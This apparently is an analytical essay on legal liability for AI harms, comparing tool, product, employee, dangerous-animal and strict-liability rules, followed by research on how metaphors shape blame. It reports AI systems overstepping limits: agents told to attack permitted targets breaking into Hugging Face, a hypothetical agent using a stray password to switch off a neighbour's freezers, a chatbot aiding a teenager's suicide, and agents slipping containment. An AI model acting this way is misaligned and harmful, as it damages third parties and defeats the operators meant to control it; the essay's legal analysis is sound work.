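This makes it hard to find anyone who intended the harm. An appeals court let the *Hit Man* case go ahead in 1997 after Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it meant the book to help murderers. An AI company is unlikely to concede anything similar. Incitement is hard to prove for the same reason. Since 1969 American law has protected people who advocate violence unless their words are directed to producing imminent lawless action and are likely to produce it. "Directed to" implies a purpose, and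 so far the law has attributed purposes only to persons. A chatbot could therefore make violence more likely without anyone legally inciting it.

Most of the deaths McHugh describes are suicides. Adam Raine, who was 16, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about his depression. At first it encouraged him to seek support, but eventually it stopped and gave him practical help with ending his life. McHugh counts at least a dozen suicides, two murders and a mass shooting in which people have cited a chatbot as a direct or contributing factor. One public database lists 19 deaths connected to AI between January 2025 and July 2026.

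We can't tell from these numbers how many of the people would have died anyway. Some were already ill or in despair, and the database doesn't include people a chatbot persuaded to get help. The transcripts are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but weaker evidence of how much difference it made.

The slogan is no help with Raine, since the user was the victim. Latour's account fits a chatbot better than a gun, because a gun can change what its owner wants only by being there, while a chatbot can agree with someone, supply reasons and keep the conversation going for weeks. The family of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old mother who walked into traffic on an Alabama interstate, alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT fuelled her belief that she was a prophet, even after she told it she had been in hospital for her mental health.

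The comparison to a gun on the table also fits these cases, because a company that offers a chatbot to the public can expect some users to be in crisis. But the harm may have no single trigger. Raine's conversations began with homework, and a tester who tried one alarming question at a time could easily miss a failure that develops over months.

Companies can change a chatbot after people have started using it, while a gun maker can't quickly alter every gun it has sold. In April McHugh asked ChatGPT how a hired killer might avoid the police, and it answered at once. In July it refused every version of the question, though one reporter's test doesn't show how reliable the refusals are. Being able to change the chatbot makes it harder for a company to say that what happens after the sale is the customer's responsibility. A developer that has published a model's weights can't change the copies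 people have downloaded.

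## Tools, products, employees and dogs: who is legally responsible

Courts have to decide claims about AI agents using law made for other things, so the comparison they choose can determine who pays. The law already has a rule for most of the things people compare AI to. Someone who injures a neighbour with a tool is usually responsible for the injury. The maker is responsible for a defective product, the employer for an employee, and the keeper for a dangerous animal. A company that blasts rock with explosives pays for the damage even if it took every precaution.

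Some of these rules make someone liable only for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Others impose strict liability, which applies even to someone who was careful.

### One harm under five rules

Suppose a supermarket uses an AI agent to lower the electricity bill of its cold store. Part of the bill depends on the whole building's peak power use. To reduce that peak, the agent finds a password for the building's control system and switches off the freezers next door, where a medical wholesaler keeps its stock. Vaccines worth $200,000 spoil. Nobody told the agent to do this, and its instructions prohibited it from touching other tenants' equipment.

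The table shows roughly what the wholesaler would have to prove in an American court, though the details vary between states.

| The agent is like | Who pays | What the wholesaler must prove |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | Its user, the supermarket | The supermarket used the agent carelessly, and this caused the loss |
| A defective product | Its maker, the developer | The agent was defective when the developer supplied it, and the defect caused the loss; for a design flaw, often also that a safer design was practical |
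| An employee | The employer, probably the supermarket | The agent did something that would be a legal wrong for an employee, in the course of its work |
| A dangerous animal | The keeper, probably the supermarket | The keeper knew, or had reason to know, that this agent had a dangerous tendency (for a wild animal, this step is unnecessary) |
| Blasting | Whoever carries on the activity | Running such agents is abnormally dangerous even with due care, and this is the kind of harm that makes it so |

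Under the tool rule, the supermarket is liable only if it was careless. It ran an agent on a network that reached its neighbour's freezers, which looks careless. But if it followed the developer's advice and didn't know the password existed, it may have taken reasonable care, in which case it would owe the wholesaler nothing.

Under the product rule, the wholesaler would have to argue that the agent's design was defective. It could say the agent should have asked before using a password nobody had given it, and the developer would reply that customers won't buy an agent that keeps asking. Product liability is strict in name, but arguing about which design was practical is a lot like arguing about reasonable care. American courts have long doubted whether software is a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a chatbot app go ahead.

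The employee rule suits the wholesaler much better, because the wholesaler doesn't have to show that the employer was careless. Having forbidden the act doesn't usually help the employer either. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus although the company had told its drivers not to. The company had to pay because the driver was doing its business, even though he did it badly. An agent that switches off a neighbour's freezers to save its user money is in much the same position. It's less clear who the employer is, since the supermarket set the task, but the developer trained the agent and is the only one who can retrain it.

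Under the older rule for tame animals, an owner whose dog had shown no sign of biting was often not liable, though many states now have stricter statutes. Under the older rule, a supermarket whose agent had already used a stray password once would probably lose, while one whose agent had behaved well for a year might win. To decide whether to treat an activity like blasting, courts ask whether it carries a high risk that care can't remove, and whether it is in common use. Trimming electricity bills is probably too ordinary to qualify. Removing a model's safeguards and telling it to break into software, as OpenAI did in its tests, is more likely to qualify.

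The facts are the same in every row, but the supermarket pays in some, the developer in others, and sometimes neither does. Whether the agent wanted to spoil the vaccines makes little difference to who pays, except perhaps under the employee rule.

### When the employee is an agent

No court has had to decide which of these rules applies to the attack on Hugging Face, whose chief executive said the company would not sue for now. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), several lawyers considered what would happen if someone sued. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but that the law treats the same act by an AI agent "very differently, at least for now".

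The difference arises because an employer's liability depends on the employee having done wrong. American law prohibits intentionally breaking into a computer, and courts have so far found intent only in persons. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubts courts are ready to find it in anything else. If an agent can't commit the wrong, there may be no wrong for its employer to be liable for.

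Taken literally, this means that a company can reduce its liability by replacing a person with an agent that does exactly the same thing. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier calls this a handout to companies. They would have little reason to hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if machines were cheaper and also freed them from liability for every mistake. The difference between employees and AI agents is greatest in civil cases, because prosecutors seldom charge a company over one ordinary employee's misdeeds. If a human employee had carried out the break-in, OpenAI might not have faced criminal charges either.

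One way around the problem is to ask whether a human who did what the agent did would have broken the law. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that people already talk this way when they say that Claude infringed someone's copyright. But it warns that agents may "think" and "act" very differently from humans, which makes the question hard to answer. When Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, for example, it repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated. A court would have to decide whether to compare the model with a human who sincerely believed that, and so did not intend to harm anyone real, or with a human who saw the same evidence and probably would not have believed it.

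A simpler solution for chatbots is to treat their words as the company's own. In 2024 Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for a discount its chatbot had promised, because the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal disagreed and held the airline just as responsible for the chatbot as for the rest of its website. In June 2026, according to Schneier, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it shows above search results. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

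Schneier calculates that if 10 percent of the summaries contain mistakes, Google produces about 16,000 faulty ones every second. That number is too high, because he assumes that every one of more than five trillion searches a year produces a summary. But even a small fraction of that many errors would be a serious legal risk for a company that is legally responsible for each one, and Schneier thinks it would be good if that risk forced Google to make the feature more accurate.

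These rulings help less with hacking, because intent is part of its definition. A customer who relied on a website's false promise doesn't need to prove that the promise was intended to deceive.

### Intent and foresight

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in September that hacking law is badly equipped for AI agents. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who "intentionally" gains access, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*. Ohm accepts that agents are not independent of the companies that create them, but nobody at those companies intended the agents' access. Just Security says that criminal law has traditionally held a technology's operator responsible, and that generative AI blurs the line between a tool and someone who acts.

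Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks criminal charges would probably fail. According to eNCA, Calo said the company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. Many American criminal codes use a less strict test, often defining recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The case against OpenAI might therefore be somewhat stronger than Calo's explanation suggests, but prosecutors would still have to show that someone at the company knew of the risk and ignored it.

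In *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, the programmer mortoray (2026) argues that the companies intended the hacking because they chose what to train their models on, which behaviour to reward and which tools to provide, and advertised that the models could find security flaws. mortoray adds that someone who tries to hack one system and ends up in another still meant to hack.

That last step doesn't apply to OpenAI's test. The company told its models to attack programs it had permission to attack, so there was no unlawful intent to carry over to Hugging Face. Someone who teaches lock-picking isn't guilty of burglary just because a student later commits one. But mortoray's list of choices is good evidence that a careful company could have foreseen trouble.

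Foresight is enough for negligence, so several of the lawyers consider a civil case more promising. According to Calo, OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent if sued, but later companies would find that harder. Proving that they could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". The rule for tame animals is similar, since a first bite puts the owner on notice. But one company's incident puts the whole industry on notice, while a dog's bite does this only for its own owner.

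A claimant may not need to know what happened inside the model. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from that fact alone. The inference works because everyone knows what a car should do at a red light, but there is no such agreement about how much containment a careful developer provides. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to keep its documents about the attack, which could help show what the company knew.

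### Whose tool, and whose product?

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, prefers to compare AI to a tool. Brinsa reports that at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Ferguson objected to "anthropomorphizing" AI. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He wants to rely on consumer protection and product liability law before anyone writes new rules. Five days after the event, Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the agency was investigating the industry for possible dangers to consumers.

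Two years earlier, in the case about AI-written consumer reviews, Ferguson had used the same comparison to defend the company, Rytr, against the FTC's charge of supplying the means to deceive. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) objected that pencils, paper and printers also supply the means to deceive, and that people have used almost every technology since the sharpened stick for something illegal. The complaint did not identify any published review written with Rytr.

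Ferguson's dissent distinguishes the Rytr case from earlier ones. In a 1922 case, a clothing company supplied shops with garments falsely labelled as wool, and the Supreme Court held it responsible even though the shops knew the truth. The labels were deceptive no matter who used them. In another case, a clockmaker knew that a firm licensing its trademark was using it to mislead buyers, and did nothing to stop it. Rytr's service, by contrast, had honest uses, and nobody had shown that the company knew of any fraud. The FTC, under Ferguson's leadership, set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

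Ferguson's two positions are consistent because the tool comparison always makes the user responsible. Rytr's customers were the users in 2024, so the comparison protected Rytr. OpenAI was using its own models in July 2026, so the comparison counts against OpenAI. But the comparison applies only if someone told the tool to do what it did. OpenAI told its models to break into software and how they were allowed to do it. The models followed the first instruction and ignored the second, which a tool like a hammer can't do.

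Some people who dislike the phrase "rogue AI" compare a developer that blames a rogue model to a carmaker that sells cars with faulty brakes and then blames "rogue cars". They agree with Ferguson that the machine is no excuse, but they blame the maker instead of the driver. This distinction made no difference for OpenAI in July, since it was both maker and driver, but it mattered a great deal at PocketOS, where an agent deleted a company's database and four companies were involved. Brinsa separates three roles: the developer who designs how an agent behaves, the deployer who gives it access, and the user who makes the request. One company may have all three roles or only one.

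The comparison to brakes also makes the case seem simpler than it is. Everyone knows what brakes are for, and an engineer can show that a pair failed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were too effective at the wrong task, so a claimant couldn't point to a breakdown and would have to show what a better design would have done.

In the United States, a law specific to guns, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, bars most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Its exceptions include some defects and companies that knowingly break laws on selling guns. Mexico relied on the second exception, arguing that American gun companies were helping dealers they knew were supplying traffickers. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The Court said that a company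 aids a crime only if it takes part in it and wants it to succeed. Knowing that some unidentified dealers break the law and doing little to stop them isn't enough.

AI developers have no comparable statute. The gun statute protects companies from claims about what a third party did unlawfully. If Congress gave AI developers an exact copy, it would probably protect a developer whose model wrote a fraudster's letter. It would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because no third party was involved.

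### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center think medieval English animal law would be a better guide. Their "canine agentic framework" sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held responsible for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
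|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot, which gave business owners false legal advice | Fox: a published model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients or drives a car | Wolf: agents that earn money, write software and create more agents |

The owner of a Pomeranian or a pit bull fixes its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms, but the pit bull's owner is more closely regulated. People largely tolerated foxes and killed wolves. The framework improves on the tool comparison by having separate categories for systems that do things nobody asked for and systems with no identifiable user. According to Weinstock, working dogs were also tools, but very dangerous ones. Owners could be made to pay for the harm their dogs caused without the dogs being considered legal persons.

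The category of wolves needs careful limits. Farrar treats the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI had started the runs, and it traced the attack to its own models a day after noticing suspicious activity. Those agents were more like a pit bull that had jumped the fence. A company should remain responsible for agents it loses control of, just as the keeper of an escaped tiger generally remains liable under the common law.

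Dogs are also trained mostly by their owners, whereas AI models are trained mostly by their developers. Few people would sue a dog's breeder over an attack. But every customer of an AI developer gets a copy of the model with the same tendencies. If thousands of dogs from one kennel attacked people in the same situation, people would first ask whether the kennel was at fault.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

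In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would sometimes do harm for which nobody is to blame. The argument is roughly:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and they lack that control if they can't predict what it will do.
2. A machine that learns develops behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
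3. So neither of them is responsible for the harm that results.
4. The machine isn't responsible either, because it isn't a person.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap. mortoray complains that AI companies now use this argument as a defence.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected.

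In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for self-driving tests. The safety driver was looking down. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but so were the people who designed a system that relied on one person to stay alert and catch its mistakes.

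Comparing AI to a tool makes it more likely that one person will take nearly all the blame, as in a crumple zone, because the comparison starts with whoever was using the tool. Matthias's argument instead holds no one responsible. Both conclusions are more tempting when it is hard to work out what each of several people contributed.

The best reply to Matthias concerns step 1. Developers can't predict exactly what a model will do, but responsibility rarely requires them to. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that it was enough that anyone could have foreseen a child burning himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion. Likewise, OpenAI needed to foresee only that models told to break into things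 might break into the wrong thing, not that they would attack Hugging Face for clues about a scorer.

So the gap narrows as incidents accumulate, which is Calo's point in a different form, but it doesn't close completely. A developer may take every reasonable precaution and still cause a kind of harm nobody has seen before. Blaming that developer would be unfair, but the victim bears the loss unless somebody else pays. Strict liability fills that part of the gap by requiring payment without blame.

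### Paying with or without fault

Tokson describes a disagreement over whether AI companies should be strictly liable when an agent breaks out, or liable only if they were negligent. Invented figures can illustrate the difference.

Suppose a developer wants to run a security test worth $500,000 to it. There is a 2 percent chance that the models will get out and do $50 million of damage to other people, so the expected damage is $1 million. Better containment would cost $400,000 and cut the chance to 0.5 percent, which would reduce the expected damage to $250,000. Reasonable care requires the containment because it would prevent $750,000 of expected damage for $400,000.

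Under negligence, a developer that installs the containment owes nothing if the models get out anyway, so it spends $400,000 to run a test worth $500,000. Under strict liability it also expects to pay $250,000 in damages, which brings the total to $650,000, so it cancels the test. On these figures strict liability gives the better result, because the test costs society more than it is worth. But if other companies would learn something worth $300,000 from the test, it is worth $800,000 in total and should go ahead, yet the developer would still cancel it under strict liability.

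Neither rule works well for the largest harms, since a company can't pay out more than it has. In earlier work, Weil proposed addressing this with punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse.

American politicians are similarly divided. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". This would hold makers responsible, whereas Ferguson's comparison of AI to a tool points to users. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, also says that existing law applies to AI, according to Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers (2026) in *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*. But Stanciuc notes that it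 remains unclear whether the law would blame the company that built a model or the business that used it. Weil fears that an agent could do something criminal by human standards "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

Several bills would settle part of the question of who is responsible, and each follows one of the comparisons. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed treating AI systems as products, so that people could sue their developers under federal law. Also in 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers from liability when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, if the developers publish enough about them. Her bill treats AI as a skilled person's tool. After the attack on Hugging Face, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models'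 hacking abilities. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, as blasting companies are.

The European Union treats AI as a product. Its new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, and makes it easier to prove a defect in a technically complex product. But only individuals can claim under it, so it wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face or the wholesaler with the spoiled vaccines.

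The wholesaler's position under the American bills would depend on what the agent did and who made it. If using the stray password counts as hacking, the Hawley–Murphy bill would let the wholesaler sue the developer, but the wholesaler would have to show that the limits on the agent were unreasonable. Trahan's draft would remove that burden. Without either bill, the wholesaler would probably sue the supermarket first. Agreeing that the agent intended nothing would not settle whom the wholesaler should sue.

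## How comparisons affect what people believe about AI

A juror may look for the person who used an AI agent if they think of it as a tool, or for its employer if they think of it as an employee. Andrew Ferguson's objection to human-like language about AI makes most sense if wording can change minds this way. But people may also choose comparisons that fit what they already believe. Someone who calls AI a thief may distrust it because of the comparison, or may have chosen the comparison after seeing an AI system imitate their drawings.

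### What Americans compare AI to

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They recruited 12,933 people, about 1,000 a month, during 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. Removing unusable answers, including 276 that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, left 11,790 comparisons. A program grouped similar answers, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 types.

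| AI is like a... | Share of answers | Trend over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear trend |
| Brain | 10% | No clear trend |
| Search engine | 9% | Down |
| Assistant | 8% | Up |
| Robot | 8% | Up |
| Computer | 7% | Down |
| Teacher | 3% | Up |
| Friend | 2% | Up |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear trend |

The "tool" group includes hammers, calculators and engines. One person compared AI to a car engine because "the more you put into it the more you get out of it", which is a point about effort, not aims or safety. So we can't tell from the 10 percent how many Americans think AI has no goals.

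Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like each comparison was by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" was more likely than "it" to replace "AI". "He is a teacher" is a more probable sentence than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as human-like. The share of human-like comparisons rose by 34 percent over the period. A similar automatic score for warmth rose by 41 percent, but that score is rather crude. For example, one participant's comparison of AI to a dog that can be loving but "may suddenly bite" still counted as warm.

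The participants also answered questions about how much they trusted AI and whether they were willing to use it. Those who gave warm comparisons, or ones that made AI sound competent, tended to trust it more. So did those who compared it to a god or a brain, while those who called it a thief trusted it less. Together, age, gender, ethnicity, survey date and how often people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the comparisons and their scores raised this to 21 percent. For willingness to use AI, the figure rose from 10 to 18 percent. People who made human-like comparisons trusted AI slightly more overall, but women trusted it less than men did even though they made more of these comparisons.

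### Why a survey can't settle the question

A comparison can be correlated with trust in AI without causing it. Suppose that 80 percent of frequent users trust AI and 20 percent of other people do, whatever they compare it to. Suppose also that 60 of 100 frequent users compare AI to a friend, and 20 of 100 other people do. Then 65 percent of the people who compare AI to a friend trust it, while only 40 percent of the rest do.

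- Of the 80 people who compare AI to a friend, 48 + 4 = 52 trust it, or 65 percent.
- Of the 120 who don't, 32 + 16 = 48 trust it, or 40 percent.

The gap is 25 points, although the comparison has no effect on anyone. Frequent use leads to both the trust and the comparison.

Cheng and colleagues controlled for frequency of use, so it doesn't explain their results. But they couldn't control for things they hadn't measured, such as whether a chatbot had recently given someone bad advice. People may also choose a friendly comparison because they already trust AI. And because the researchers surveyed different people each month, they couldn't see whether anyone changed their mind. They acknowledge that their data can't establish causes, but they suggest that thinking of AI as a tool may be more accurate than thinking of it as a genie or a god, and warn designers that figurative language may affect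 how people behave. That may be good advice, but it needs support from experiments.

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign each person to read one comparison or another. If the groups are large, they will contain about the same proportion of frequent AI users, and of people with any other trait, including traits nobody thought to measure. If the groups then give clearly different answers, the comparison is the likely cause.

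### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city, with the same statistics in both versions. When asked what the city should do, 74 percent of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent of the virus group. The rest mostly proposed reforms, such as better schools. Only 3 percent of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that influenced them most. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) found an effect even among people who couldn't remember the metaphor.

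In a second experiment in 2011, changing a single word produced a gap of 17 points. But the effect disappeared when people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. The metaphor also had no effect on which aspect of the crime problem people wanted to investigate when it appeared in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor affects how people interpret what they read after it. If they are right, comparing AI to a loaded gun should have more effect at the start of an article than at the end.

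Other researchers had trouble reproducing these results. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people, and added a group whose report called crime a "problem". None of the experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. In the largest, 53 percent of the beast group, 55 percent of the virus group and 56 percent of the "problem" group chose an enforcement measure first. In two of the experiments, people also gave their views before reading the report. They moved towards enforcement whichever version they read, so reading about crime seems to have mattered more than the metaphor.

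Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that one of the five answer options had changed in meaning. In 2011 people had rated neighbourhood watch programmes as closer to enforcement, but by 2014 they rated them as closer to reform. The largest of the earlier experiments and a new one with 526 people both showed the expected effect, of about 5 percentage points, when those programmes were counted as reform. The combined results pointed in the opposite direction when the programmes were counted as enforcement, so the effect is not very convincing.

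Their second new experiment is better evidence because it left out the ambiguous answer. In it, 521 people chose between more police patrols and education reform. Patrols were chosen by 61 percent of the beast group and 53 percent of the virus group. That 8-point gap is less than half as large as the gap in the first 2011 experiment.

Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, also reported an effect among 115 students and graduates. But they tested only for a difference in the predicted direction, and they left out the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they included those answers, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

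The broadest evidence comes from *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019), which combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Each study compared a metaphorical description of a political subject with a non-metaphorical one, a requirement that excluded the crime experiments of 2011. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read the metaphor will lean further towards the view it suggests than a randomly chosen person who did not about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the metaphor had no effect.

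Metaphorical words alone had an effect of 0.04, while messages built around a metaphorical idea, such as news reports that treat an election as a contest of strategy, had an effect of 0.22. Some of that larger effect may come from the messages' content, since they can also differ in what they tell readers. The arguments about fire and jet engines are more like these messages than like single words because they include reasons. The average effect may be slightly too high, because studies published in journals found larger effects (0.13) than studies that appeared elsewhere (0.05), although that difference could be due to chance.

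These studies date from 2000 to 2017, before most people had used a chatbot. Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may matter only when readers need it to understand the subject, and most people already have some idea of what crime is. Comparisons could therefore have more influence on beliefs about AI, which most people understand less well, but we can't assume that they do.

### Blaming the system, the user or the company

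Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had people in Britain and the United States read a story in which an AI system takes money by hacking into bank accounts. Participants then rated how much the system and its user were each to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100. In one of the five studies, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story.

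| What happens in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it decides to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides both to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |

Participants were quite willing to blame a machine. They blamed the AI much more when it chose the method itself, but no more than that when it also chose the goal. The version in which the AI chose only the method is the closest to the deletion of PocketOS's database.

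People blamed a human even more. Another study reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack. Blame for the person averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision.

Ferguson worries that companies will use human-like descriptions of AI as an excuse. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study that found people who attribute a mind to an AI system blame it more and hold the humans involved less accountable. Their own results are more reassuring. When they added a developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. However, this developer had either skipped security tests or ignored their results, and people might be more forgiving of a company that had taken reasonable care.

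A fifth study came closer to testing the effect of a description. It split the AI into a language model that made the plan and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, blame for the user averaged 28, compared with 50 when the story described the AI as a single system. A lawyer defending a user might therefore benefit from describing an agent as several components. But participants weren't randomly assigned to the two descriptions. They were recruited for different studies, and those in the later one were nearly eight years older on average, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

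Carro and Lagnado mostly changed what the AI did rather than what they called it. Their results show that people reasonably pay attention to who made which decision. The results don't show whether calling the same system a tool or an agent would change whom people blame. The studies also didn't measure how dangerous people thought AI was.

To test the effect of a label, researchers could give everyone the same account of the PocketOS deletion but randomly vary whether it calls the system a tool or an agent. They could then ask who was to blame and how risky such systems are. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, they would need about 1,300 people in each group, and almost 10,000 for an effect of 0.04. Carro and Lagnado had between about 50 and 90 people in each group, which was enough to detect the large differences they found but far too few to detect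 effects this small.

### Finding the assumptions in a comparison

Even a comparison that persuades nobody can contain a hidden assumption. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) offers a method for finding such assumptions. Stone sorted 685 metaphors from a research database into themes and checked the themes against 82 studies of political language. The resulting list has 49 frames, of which 22 are main frames and the rest are narrower versions, such as "race" under "journey" and "car" under "machine". Stone's list groups comparisons by type of story, unlike Maas's catalogue of analogies.

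Stone's method has roughly three steps. The analyst first identifies the frame from the speaker's words, then asks what the frame presents as the problem, its cause, the moral judgement and the solution, and what it leaves out. Finally, the analyst looks for other frames the speaker could have used.

Stone's method works well on Yann LeCun's car without brakes, though Stone doesn't discuss it. LeCun uses the car as an example of the stupid mistakes that a robot takeover would require. The comparison frames AI as a "machine", specifically a "car". In this frame, the problem is a missing part, the cause is incompetence, the engineers are to blame, and the solution is to hire better ones. But a car also has a driver and stays where it is parked, so the frame leaves out AI systems that look for ways around their safeguards.

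If AI development is compared to a race, leaving out safety equipment can be a calculated risk instead of a stupid mistake, because racing teams remove weight from their cars to go faster. The problem is then pressure from competitors, and the solution is rules that apply to every team. LeCun's comparison to a car depends on the builders having no good reason to leave anything out. OpenAI's argument that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground suggests that builders sometimes have such a reason.

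The method depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. Stone notes that describing a nation's future as "the path of a boat" could count as either a journey metaphor or a machine metaphor, and leaves it to later research to test whether different people would classify metaphors the same way. Stone also calls well-chosen metaphors "highly persuasive", but the average effect found by Brugman and colleagues is too small to support that claim. Identifying an assumption also doesn't show that it is false. AI companies may be more like ordinary carmakers or more like racing teams, and we can find out by looking at which safeguards they leave out and why.
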